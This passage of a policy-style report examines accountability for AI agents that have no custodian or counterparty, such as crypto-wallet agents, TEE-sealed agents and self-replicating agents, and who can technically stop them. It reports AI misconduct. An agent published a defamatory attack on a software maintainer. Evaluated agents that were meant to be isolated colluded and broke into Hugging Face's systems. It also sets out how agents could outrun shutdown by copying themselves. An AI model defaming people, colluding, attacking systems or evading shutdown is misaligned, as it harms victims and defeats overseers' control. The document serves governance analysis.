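# Accountability for AI systems that have no custodian and no contractual counterparty

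## What does it mean for an AI system to have no custodian and no counterparty?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, selects and carries out actions such as sending messages, running code, buying services or moving money. Nearly every agent in use today depends on accounts that one person or company opened and that another company can close. Since about 2024, some developers have built agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and run on computers that no single company manages. If such an agent does harm after its maker has died, disappeared or lost control of it, the person harmed needs to find someone who can stop the program and, separately, someone who is accountable for the damage.

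An *ownerless system* is a running AI system with no custodian and no counterparty. A *custodian* is a person or body that holds the system's means of acting for it and can withdraw them. A *counterparty* is a person or body that has made an agreement about the system that someone can enforce against them. The word "ownerless" refers to practical control and does not settle legal ownership or liability. A court may well decide that a particular person owns the program or owes compensation for it, even if nobody can find that person or that person cannot switch it off.

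### From an ordinary service to an ownerless one

A small firm might use an agent to answer customers' email. The firm accepts an AI company's terms of service, pays by card and receives an API key, a secret string that its software sends with every request to identify the account to bill. It rents a server from a cloud company on similar terms and runs the agent there. If the agent begins to insult customers, the firm can shut it down. The AI company can also stop it by revoking the key, and the cloud company can do so by suspending the server. The bank can block the card, and the other services then lapse for lack of payment. An injured customer who knows nothing about these arrangements can still sue the firm, because its name is at the bottom of every message.

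In computer security, the key is a *capability*, something whose possession lets a system act. Funds, accounts and permissions are also capabilities. The AI company, the cloud company and the bank are each the custodian of one capability, and each is also a counterparty because it has a contract with the firm. The firm is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

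*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identity records for agents, distinguishes two ties between an agent and a human. Ownership links the agent to the person responsible for it. Delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 within a set period. When that permission expires, Alice remains responsible for the agent. Such a record is useful only if Alice is a real person and still alive.

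*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels on the way to a self-sovereign agent, an AI system that pays for, maintains and extends its own operation without continuing human involvement. The email agent is at Level 1. A sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment, and shutting down the process or revoking the credentials stops it. At Level 2, the agent controls money and can expect to earn at least as much as it spends. The sponsor can no longer stop it by withholding funds, but it still depends on one machine or account, and whoever controls that can stop it no matter how much money it has.

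At Level 3 the agent can rent further machines, copy its keys, memory and instructions to them, and carry on from there. Closing one account then removes one copy. Qu and colleagues state the condition for survival as an inequality between two rates:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which new working copies start, and the right side is the rate at which other people shut copies down. If hosts remove three copies a week and the agent starts four, the lineage grows. These rates are averages, so a lineage of two or three copies could still vanish if hosts happened to remove them all in one week. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own code and tactics when platforms change their rules. Qu and colleagues accept that no agent has reached that level.

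At all four levels, an agent that calls a commercial model over the internet stops working if the company behind the model refuses its requests, however much money is in the agent's wallet. To prevent this, the launcher needs a model that no company has to serve.

### What such a system consists of

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights have been published. The weights, or parameters, of a language model are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models on servers it controls and sells access to the models, but it has published the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone can run a copy. A publisher cannot recall the copies. Hu and Rong point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) that a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, can run a compressed model of 27 billion parameters, so monitoring data centres would not detect its use.

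A model by itself only turns text into more text. The software that turns it into an agent is called a *harness*. It contains the standing instructions, the memory, the list of tools the model may use, and the loop that feeds results back to the model. Open-source harnesses such as OpenClaw and ElizaOS are free to copy. Changing one takes hours, while training a new model takes months, and whoever runs the copy can remove the safeguards.

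Money can be held without a custodian on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many independent computers keep in common. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a transfer requires a signature from the paying account's *private key*, which is a secret number. In a *self-custodial wallet*, only the holder has this key, and no bank or exchange acts as an intermediary.

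Writing on agents and payments often groups agents that have no custodian with agents that have one. *SoK* (2026), a study of the security of agents in commerce, deliberately counts on-chain wallets, custodial accounts and delegated payment credentials as "digital wallets". This suits a study of theft, since thieves can target all three, but it obscures whether an agent has a custodian, which matters for accountability. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, report that several established payment companies now let agents buy things through existing payment networks and bank accounts. Such an agent has a custodian, while an agent with a self-custodial wallet does not. Anyone who kept a copy of the key to a self-custodial wallet, including the person who launched the agent, can still empty it.

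A *smart contract* is a program that its author places on a blockchain and that the network's computers run. *Validators*, meaning those computers or the people who operate them, earn fees for checking and ordering transactions, and on many networks they lose a deposit if they cheat. If one validator refuses to process a transaction, the others will process it. Hu and Rong (2026) note in *Sovereign Agents* that even the author cannot change or end a smart contract unless its code allows it.

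Having every validator repeat every computation takes a lot of computing power, and Allen and colleagues conclude that heavier computation has to happen off the blockchain. This includes running a language model. In practice, an agent's money and some of its rules may be on the blockchain, but its model runs on an ordinary machine that somebody owns, powers and can unplug.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. It can also send outsiders a signed proof of which program is running. An agent can generate its private key inside a TEE, so that no human, including whoever launched the agent, ever has the key. NVIDIA has offered the feature on its H100 chips since June 2024, and Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a language model with 8 billion parameters.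 They also stress that TEEs were designed with software attacks in mind, and that the makers of the current server versions gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. The operator can also still turn the machine off.

The last component is the *permissionless compute network*, a market in which anyone can rent computing power, or rent it out, without a company's approval. The industry calls these networks DePIN (decentralised physical infrastructure networks), and examples include Akash and io.net. A protocol matches the two sides, so the renter signs nothing with a named provider. Phala, another such network, adds TEEs, so its hosts cannot see what they are hosting.

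### Being able to stop a system, and having to answer for it

The same few companies can stop the email agent, have the right to stop it and would probably pay for the damage. This makes it easy to confuse four things that are separate when a system has no owner.

The ability to stop a system is separate from the right to stop it, which comes from law or agreement. A thief who steals an agent's private key can end the agent by draining its wallet, without any right to do so. A judge may have the right to order a shutdown that no one knows how to carry out. Hu and Rong, in *Sovereign Agents*, find the same distinction in the work of Stephen Krasner, a scholar of international relations, who separates authority, a mutually recognised right to act, from control, which force or technical means can secure without any such right. Hu and Rong use "override power" for the factual ability to intervene,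 and "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the systems an agent runs on resist intervention.

Moral responsibility and legal liability are also distinct. The law can make an employer pay for an employee's careless driving even when the employer did nothing wrong. Conversely, someone who knowingly released a dangerous agent may deserve blame even where the law gives victims no way to recover their losses. Neither requires that the person can still stop the system, just as someone who starts a fire is responsible for it even after nobody can put it out.

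### Four routes into the condition

The most direct route is for a developer to give an agent its own wallet, start it and deliberately keep no means of regaining access. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach" and describe three arrangements for the earnings of the agent's copies. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the developer gives up both control and income. If all the copies share one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can halt them by withdrawing the money. In the intermediate arrangement, each copy has a private wallet but pays part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, many early cases will leave a trail of payments that leads towards a human.

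An AI agent can lose its custodian without anyone deciding that it should. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design not based on any observed case of this kind, imagines an owner who dies, an owner who loses the key, and a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that governs a program or a fund through the votes of its token holders) whose members drift away. The blockchain records none of these events, and the agent goes on trading. Hu and Fangting write that such an agent can only go bankrupt. It freezes when it cannot pay for its next transaction, and it revives when anyone, even decades later, adds funds to its wallet. This is plausible for a smart contract, which stays on the blockchain whether or not it has funds, but doubtful for a language model on a rented machine. When the rent stops, the host will let the machine to someone else,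 and a person or another program would have to install the software again.

In other cases an owner exists but nobody can find them. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent as "of unknown ownership", and the AI Incident Database lists its deployer as unknown. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the affair a "social experiment". Nothing in these accounts suggests that the operator had lost control, and they could probably have shut the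 agent down in a minute. But a court could not have summoned them, because nobody knew who they were.

Escape is nearly the reverse. Everyone knows who the owner is, and the owner wants the agent to stop, but the agent or an intruder has copied the agent's software and keys to machines outside the owner's control, by the same steps as in Qu and colleagues' Level 3. The owner can cancel any accounts and credentials that the copy took, but whether that is enough to stop it depends on what it has acquired since.

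How an AI system lost its custodian affects who can be approached afterwards. If the owner died, there is an estate. If the developer deliberately cut ties with the system, a court can examine that choice. If the agent escaped, its owner will usually want to help.

### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong distinguish two failures. In an *accountability gap*, no one can identify and address a principal. In an *incapacitation gap*, someone can identify a principal, but acting against that principal does not stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' money to hide who paid whom. It kept running after a court sent its co-founder to prison. Tornado Cash contains no AI, but it illustrates the same problem. A system can have either gap, both, or neither.

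| | The principal can stop the system | The principal cannot stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can reach the principal** | Neither gap: the firm with the email agent | Incapacitation gap: Tornado Cash |
| **No one can reach the principal** | Accountability gap: MJ Rathbun, with its unnamed operator | Both failures: an agent whose anonymous launcher left its only key inside a TEE and kept no other access |

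In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong themselves also use "accountability gap" in an older sense, for cases in which no human can properly explain or justify what a machine did. This sense comes from a philosophical debate about "responsibility gaps". Philosophers in that debate mostly assume that some human is present and dispute whether blaming them is fair. The later definition concerns whether there is any such person to find.

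Systems can move between the cells. Tracing whoever launched a system closes an accountability gap but not an incapacitation gap, which does not result from difficulty in finding the principal. The table covers only principals, so an agent in the bottom right cell may still be running on a machine that its host could switch off, if the host knew which machine it was and had a reason to act.

### What rule by address presupposes

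Hu and Rong use the two gaps to explain why familiar regulation would miss such systems. Licences, safety assessments, fines and prison sentences all work by what they call normative address: an authority communicates a rule to someone who can understand it and act on it. Even a law that demands "privacy by design" instructs a developer to build something. Rule of this kind presupposes four conditions:

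- *Identifiability*: there is a person or organisation to address.
- *Detectability*: an authority can observe whether the addressee complies.
- *Jurisdiction*: some governing body has legitimate authority over the addressee.
- *Responsiveness*: the addressee can understand the rule, weigh the consequences and change course, and the change alters what the system does.

The conditions fail to different degrees. A TEE hides an agent's computation from the machine's operator, which weakens detectability, but the agent's public posts and most of its payments remain visible. Jurisdiction is an old difficulty that also arises with people who run ordinary companies, such as the Bitcoin miners Hu and Rong mention, who moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. The second half of responsiveness fails in a more unusual way, because a principal can be in court and fully willing to cooperate yet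 have no way to change anything.

Hu and Rong conclude that either gap is enough to defeat governance through normative address. That follows if the principal is the only possible addressee. But an authority can also write to hosts, payment companies and social media platforms, some of which control something the agent needs. Hu and Rong go partway towards this point themselves, since they want rules to apply to those who build the infrastructure.

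### A hypothetical agent

Suppose a person using a false name downloads an open-weight model and an open-source harness. The launcher rents a machine through a permissionless compute network, creates a self-custodial wallet with a few thousand dollars in cryptocurrency, and opens a social media account for the agent. The agent's standing instructions are to publish commentary on small companies, sell longer reports to subscribers, and spend the income on rent for the machine. The launcher logs in occasionally for some months, then stops. The newsletter agent continues to publish. One day it falsely posts that a family-owned manufacturer is insolvent. Suppliers start demanding cash in advance, and the manufacturer loses two large orders.

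The manufacturer wants the post removed, the agent switched off and its losses compensated. The platform can remove the post because it is the custodian of the social media account. The newsletter agent is therefore ownerless only with respect to its money and computing power, and many real systems are probably mixed in this way. If the platform suspended the account, the agent would still have its wallet and machine and could keep sending reports to its subscribers. The host could switch off the machine, but the manufacturer does not know who the host is, and the host does not know what the tenant is running. No bank holds the money. The launcher may be dead, in hiding or unaware that the program is still running.

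Three facts about the newsletter agent are left open because the answers to later questions depend on them: whether the launcher kept a copy of the private key, whether the machine runs the agent inside a TEE, and whether the software can rent a new machine without help. If the launcher has the key and the software cannot rent a new machine, the launcher can empty the wallet, and the agent will stop when its current lease runs out. If the only key is inside a TEE and the software can rent a new machine, even a willing launcher could do little to stop it.

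## Do such systems exist, and can they pay their own way?

Several AI agents have held their own money, and a few have earned some. In each of the best-known cases, though, somebody could still have switched the agent off, and agents have earned very little by selling work.

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means that the agent works without real-time human supervision. Resource autonomy means that it can obtain and spend enough to keep itself going without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it can change its methods when conditions change. The four levels described earlier add these properties in stages.

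The definition leaves out accountability. An agent could have all four properties and still have a well-known developer who takes part of the profit and is easy to sue. An agent that earns nothing and cannot copy itself could still lack a custodian if the person who launched it paid a year's rent on a permissionless compute network and then died.

### Why people build them

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people in the cryptocurrency industry why they would give up the ability to switch off their own AI agents. They interviewed 13 people for 60 to 90 minutes each, recruiting them by emailing known developers of such agents and asking for referrals. Most were developers, founders or managers at blockchain and decentralised-cloud companies. Hu and colleagues also analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and the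 Ethereum blockchain.

The main motive reported was distrust of other people. Buyers of an agent's cryptocurrency token worry that the founder will sell a large holding at once and disappear with the proceeds. One developer said that people trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans". Another argued that anyone who deposits money with an agent needs proof that nobody has left a backdoor, and that only the sealed hardware of a TEE can provide it. Others disliked the power of central platforms, or wanted a group's spending rules to run without anyone having to sign a transaction at 3 a.m.

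These customers are paying partly for the absence of a custodian. Hu and colleagues accept that a kill switch defeats the purpose, because it leaves a human in control. Demand for systems without a custodian also gives developers a commercial reason to understate the control they have kept.

People also speculated on the agents' tokens. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that all such agents had a market value of $10 billion in December 2024. Such a figure is the latest price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it does not measure money that the agents held or could have raised. One manager said that crypto enthusiasts regarded what they put into an agent as "fun tokens" and did not much mind losing it.

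The study is good evidence of what builders believe, but not of how common those beliefs are, because referrals tend to lead to people who think alike. Hu and colleagues also did not set out to interview anyone an agent had harmed.

### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Truth Terminal, the agent that made the idea famous, began as performance art. The artist Andy Ayrey launched it in June 2024 as a chatbot that posted absurd and provocative messages on Twitter. It asked for money, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Fans then launched a token called GOAT, whose market value peaked at about $1 billion in late 2024. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its Twitter account and wallet independently.

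Their account of Ayrey makes this doubtful. He considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with trustees to guide its development. Putting assets into a trust requires being able to transfer them, so Ayrey probably had access to the wallet or knew someone who did. He ran the experiment under his own name and could presumably have ended it.

Truth Terminal did not get rich by working, either. Andreessen was not paying for a service, and fans created the token. The agent was apparently still active in October 2025, when a BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite described it as "fighting to become a person".

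Freysa, launched in November 2024, was a game in which an AI agent guarded a pot of money. Its developers instructed the agent never to pay the money out, and players paid a rising fee for each attempt to persuade it otherwise. After about a week, one player succeeded and won roughly $47,000. The players' fees funded the pot, and a smart contract held it, so no bank could freeze it. But the developers ran the software that passed players' messages to a language model, and they could have closed the game by turning that software off.

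### Spore.fun and its kill switch

On Spore.fun, the agents' keys were supposed to be out of human reach. The platform ran agents built with ElizaOS, the open-source harness, on Phala's network of TEEs. Each agent began by issuing a token on the Solana blockchain, depended on trading in that token to survive, and could breed new agents.

Hu and Rong wrote in *Sovereign Agents* (February 2026) that even the deployer of these agents could not unilaterally control or terminate them. Yet five months earlier, *Trustless Autonomy*, which they wrote with Liu, had quoted a developer who described Spore.fun's kill switch. If the market value of an agent's token fell for two weeks, the agent's health score triggered the switch and the server stopped running the agent.

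These statements are hard to reconcile. The rule was automatic, so the deployer of an agent with a rising token may have had no way to intervene manually. But people had written the rule, and the server enforced it whatever the agent did. Whoever could add that rule could presumably have added another. The same developer said his company's key management system let one keyholder, several keyholders together, or the votes of a decentralised autonomous organisation control an agent's updates. Under the first setting, one person decides what a supposedly self-sovereign agent will run next.

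The kill switch also removed agents when investors lost interest in them, regardless of harm, so it would have left a popular fraud running. Sealing the hardware did not protect the agents from bad information either. The developer recalled that outsiders flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent's memory wrongly recorded that it owned the token.

### The automaton

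On 17 February 2026, developer Sigil Wen announced that he had built "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* reproduces his post. Wen called the program the automaton, and his project, Conway, published the code.

Conway Research's *Automaton*, the guide that accompanies the code, describes a program that pays for its own computing power. A human creator starts the program and gives it a name and a first instruction, and the program then generates a wallet. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, and at zero it stops. If it does well, it can rent a new server, put money into a child program's wallet and write the child's instructions.

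According to the same guide, automatons run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen buys the servers, and they use models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. So Conway can withdraw the machine, and Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse to serve the model. An automaton depends less on any one model company because it can switch models, but Conway remains the host. The creator has the right to inspect every change an automaton makes to itself. The guide mentions no sealed hardware, so a creator who starts the program on an ordinary computer can probably also read the wallet's key. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project partly because it relied on centralised model companies.

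The automaton's design conceals its creator more than it limits the control of its host, Conway. Conway requires no human account, and the creator provides a cryptocurrency address during setup. If an automaton defamed someone, Conway could stop it within minutes but might be unable to tell the victim who started it.

The evidence that automatons cover their own costs comes from Wen. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, quotes an announcement on the project's website that the first automaton "is earning", with no amount given. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue. The $1,000 is spending, and an agent with such costs would have to earn as much in the same few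 minutes to break even.

### MJ Rathbun

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, gave it little attention, though nobody had advertised the agent as sovereign. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

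Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records, in a post that the AI Incident Database has copied. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in, which he took as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the article without direction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are only his estimates, and he points out that nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story.

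Whichever account is right, the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and by the time he published his post, the agent's account on GitHub, the site where it had submitted its code, was no longer active. The operator, still anonymous, offered what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology.

### How the claims hold up

| Case | Who held the keys or accounts | Who paid | Who could have stopped it | Who answered for it | Latest known status |
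|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | The agent, by reputation; probably Ayrey as well | Andreessen and buyers of tokens | Ayrey | Ayrey, under his own name | Apparently active in October 2025 |
| Freysa | A smart contract held the prize | Players | Its developers | Its developers | First game ended in November 2024 |
| Spore.fun | Sealed hardware | Buyers of the agents' tokens | The server's operators; an automatic rule also stopped failing agents | No settled answer | Described as operating in February 2026 |
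| Automaton | Its own wallet; probably its creator as well | Its creator at first, then any customers | Conway, and model companies in part | Its creator, if anyone can trace them | Wen claimed thousands in February 2026 |
| MJ Rathbun | Its operator | Presumably its operator | Its operator | Nobody under a real name | Inactive on GitHub since February 2026 |

All five had someone who could stop them. Allen and colleagues conclude the same about agents with wallets in general. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval, but operators can still shut down the models and servers it relies on. A game developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services.

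One developer told Hu and colleagues that outsiders had launched the coin associated with his team's agent. He said his team was still legally responsible for what the agent did because they controlled whether it kept running.

This list over-represents agents whose makers wanted attention. Someone who launched an agent to stay hidden would have no reason to announce it, and victims might mistake the agent for an ordinary anonymous scammer. So the lack of a documented ownerless agent is only weak evidence that none is running.

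### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent can act without anyone's permission and still have an owner. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

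OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It later paused part of its training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026).

The agents' conduct was far more alarming than anything MJ Rathbun did, but Hugging Face could complain to OpenAI, which controlled them. Still, the power to halt a system is of little use until whoever holds it learns that the system is theirs, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

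### The break-even condition

An agent with no sponsor has to pay its own bills. Qu and colleagues place the threshold for Level 2 where expected revenue over some period at least equals the cost of operating:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect on average. The costs on the right are inference (running the language model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

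Two figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of the margin. A man named Benavides reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI company, reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in certain configurations. An agent that earned $200 a week and ran M2.5 around the clock would make about $28.57 a day and spend about $24 on the model, leaving about $4.57 for all other costs.

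Neither figure is independent evidence. Benavides described his own results in a LinkedIn post, and MiniMax was promoting its own product. The figures also concern different systems, since his post dates from 2025 and the MiniMax announcement from 2026. Even on these favourable figures, a 16 per cent fall in income or a rise in the running cost to $1.20 an hour would wipe out the surplus. An agent that needed to work only 12 hours a day would have $16.57 left over.

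The condition also concerns averages. An agent that breaks even over a year can run out of money in a bad fortnight, so Qu and colleagues expect it to keep reserves.

But an agent with large enough reserves doesn't need income. At $24 a day, the $50,000 that Truth Terminal received from Andreessen would pay for more than five and a half years if it kept its value. The newsletter agent in the earlier example had a few thousand dollars, enough for several months. Profit therefore matters less for accountability than it first appears, because an agent becomes a problem once it has enough money to keep running after the person who launched it loses interest or dies.

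### What agents have actually earned

The Remote Labor Index, from 2025, tests agents on complete freelance projects of the kind clients commission online, such as animations, games and architectural designs. Qu and colleagues report a success rate of 2.5 per cent for Manus, one of the leading agents at the time. Developers have released much stronger models since, so this 2025 baseline is a poor guide to late 2026.

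The index does not measure profit either. An agent that completes one project in 40 could still make money if each fee exceeded the cost of 40 attempts and clients tolerated the 39 failures. Qu and colleagues point out that the field lacks thorough tests that count both revenue and cost.

There are few direct records of agents trying to earn money, and the sums are small. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers left language-model agents running for months. One agent, which had named itself sami, collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85, a stranger bought a copy for $5. The researchers count this as the first money any of their agents earned on its own, outside its assigned tasks.

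The agent's blog contains fuller accounts. The post *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* lists $2,370 in spending, which equals a budget of $30 a day for 79 days, and $50 in income, which is about 63 cents a day or roughly 2 per cent of the cost. The income predates the sale of the book, so it may have come from a task that the researchers set and left out of their own count. A language model presumably wrote the post, and its figures would need checking against payment records.

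All five of sami's sources of income failed within 40 days. One publishing site banned it after about 30 days of steady writing, another suspended it, and a third limited how often it could post. It lost every job it bid for in one marketplace for agents, and a second marketplace never produced any work. The companies had probably never heard of the experiment, and they cut off nearly all of the agent's income just by applying their own rules. An agent with no sponsor would have stopped running at that point, but sami's researchers kept funding it.

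According to the developer blog hlteoh37, a group of agents took in $3 in 61 days. The agents had built a free programming tool with 954 installations a week, but users left whenever the agents tried to charge for something.

By September 2026 some agents were looking for customers directly. One emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin, saying it was about 12 days old and looking for freelance work to pay for its use of a language model. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes writing to the agent out of curiosity and commissioning a piece. Much of the piece's appeal was that an AI had written it, as was probably true of sami's book. This kind of income is likely to shrink as such emails become common.

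Qu and colleagues answer that an agent need not be profitable in general, since it could make money in one narrow field or only some of the time. These few records cannot rule that out, especially since the owner of a profitable trading agent has good reason to keep quiet about it. But an agent that profits only occasionally needs savings to cover its running costs in between. Most of the decentralised agents that Qu and colleagues reviewed also had a single source of income, usually their own token, and a change in one platform's policy could end that income.

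### Copying themselves

An agent that earns more than it spends can pay for another machine and run a copy of itself there. Whether its lineage survives then depends on how fast other people remove the copies. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) reports a test of this kind of growth, using a network of servers that distribute files and rent more servers. After a person starts the first server, only economic settings control the network, and each new server inherits these settings from its parent.

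The researchers ran the program unmodified on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the market for rented servers to check it before a full launch. They call it the first self-replicating agent to acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market, using real payment infrastructure. A test on replicas supports the weaker claim that the program can carry out the steps. A simulated market contains only the suspicious hosts and suspended accounts that its designers anticipated, and sami's experience suggests that such obstacles are a large part of the difficulty.

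The design suggests that replication may need little intelligence. If a few inherited settings are enough to determine when a program rents its next server, a program that performs poorly on freelance projects may still be able to spread.

Copies also make a system harder to stop only if different parties host them. The automaton's guide describes each child as sovereign, with its own wallet. But the children run on Conway Cloud like their parents, so Conway could shut them all down, however many there were.

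## Who is technically able to stop one?

Conway could shut down every automaton because it hosts them all, but an agent assembled from separate suppliers has no such host. One party runs the machine, others process the payments or carry the messages, and most of them don't know the agent exists. Each has some control over it, but they differ considerably in what they can do and how quickly.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong ask who can decisively intervene when something has to stop, change or end. Intervening can mean at least five different acts, and a party that can perform one often cannot perform the others.

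- *Inspecting* an agent means reading its instructions, memory or computation while it runs.
- *Altering* it means changing its model, code or instructions.
- *Switching it off* means ending the program on the machine that runs it.
- *Cutting off its money* means preventing it from spending what it has or receiving more.
- *Isolating* it means leaving the program running but blocking its connection to the network.

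The newsletter agent that falsely called the manufacturer insolvent would stop posting within seconds if it were isolated. If its wallet were empty, it would stop only when the lease on its machine ran out. Neither would remove the post already online. Inspection would not stop the agent, but it might reveal the launcher's name or the private key.

### What each party can do

The table covers technical ability only, and some of these parties may have no legal right to use it.

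| Party | Inspect | Alter | Switch off | Cut off money | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | Yes, without a TEE | Yes, without a TEE | Yes | Yes, if it can read the key | Yes |
| Cloud firm | Yes, without a TEE | Yes, without a TEE | Yes | Yes, if it can read the key | Yes |
| Compute network | Leases and payments | Only if it controls updates | Only if its protocol lets it end a lease | No | No |
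| TEE manufacturer | No, by design | No, by design | No | No | No |
| Blockchain validators | Public transactions | Smart contracts only, acting together | Smart contracts only, acting together | Yes, acting together | From that blockchain only, acting together |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transactions in its coin | No | No | Yes, for its own coin | No |
| Model provider | Text sent to its model | The model's answers | In effect, if the agent has no other model | No | No |
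| Domain registrar | No | No | No | No | Only by disabling its web address |
| Internet provider | Addresses and volume of traffic | No | No | No | Yes, for machines it connects |
| Social platform | Activity on its service | No, but it can delete posts | No | Income earned there | Only from its own users |

A cloud firm and a person who rents out a computer through a permissionless network have the same control over their own hardware. But the cloud firm also has its customers' account and payment details, so it can find the right machine when someone complains.

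A domain registrar, which sells names such as example.com, has limited power to stop an agent. If it suspends a name, the website disappears from that address, but the server behind it keeps running. The agent can buy another name or post elsewhere.

A model provider can refuse to serve an agent that pays for model access by the request. It can do so even if the agent pays in cryptocurrency and needs no bank account. Qu and colleagues mention two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models this way. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such power over copies that other people run.

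A compute network's options depend on which controls its developers kept. For example, a single person holding the kind of update key described earlier could rewrite an agent without accessing the machine it runs on.

As Hu and Rong stress, the manufacturer of a TEE cannot access a chip it has sold, but it does have some indirect influence. Outsiders can trust the signed proof a TEE sends them only because the manufacturer vouches for the chip's signing key. If the manufacturer stopped vouching for that key, the agent would keep running, but customers who insisted on a valid proof would refuse to deal with the agent. Hu and Rong's later paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, counts TEE vendors among the parties that control technical chokepoints.

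### A sealed machine can still lose power

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from interference by its host, but the host can still cut off the program's electricity and network connection. Some compute networks pay hosts for verified uptime, so a host that does this loses income, but nothing in the payment scheme prevents it.

Switching off a sealed machine may also cost the victim money. If the agent's only private key was inside, nobody may be able to move the money in its wallet again, including any that a court might have awarded as compensation.

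### Applying the table to the newsletter agent

The newsletter agent runs an open-weight model on its own rented machine, so no model provider can cut it off. The social platform can close its account. Whether other measures would work depends on facts the example left open.

The host can end the program or disconnect it, which stops the agent if the host's machine has the only copy. Without a trusted execution environment (TEE), the host can also read the machine's memory, copy the private key and empty the wallet.

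A host may still be able to stop a program that can rent new machines. The program cannot rent anything after it loses power, so it survives only if a copy is already running elsewhere. Cutting the power without warning may therefore work where a week's notice would fail, because the notice would give the program time to start a copy.

A launcher who kept the private key can still drain the agent's wallet, with or without a TEE, unless the agent has moved its money to a new wallet.

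The host also has to learn that it is running the system, and tracing payments is one way to find out. A subscriber who bought a report knows the wallet's address, and the blockchain publicly records where that wallet sends its rent. If the compute network publishes its hosts' payment addresses, an investigator might identify the machine. That could take weeks, and a small manufacturer would have to pay for the work.

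### Hu and Rong's six layers

Hu and Rong argue that agents on decentralised infrastructure can escape this kind of interference altogether. In *Sovereign Agents*, they divide what such an agent depends on into six layers and give a reason for each layer why nobody there is accountable for the agent.

- *Physical*: the owners of cables, wireless networks and data centres carry data whatever it contains, much as a highway authority does not answer for where drivers go.
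- *Internet protocol*: providers route traffic by its address and cannot read encrypted contents.
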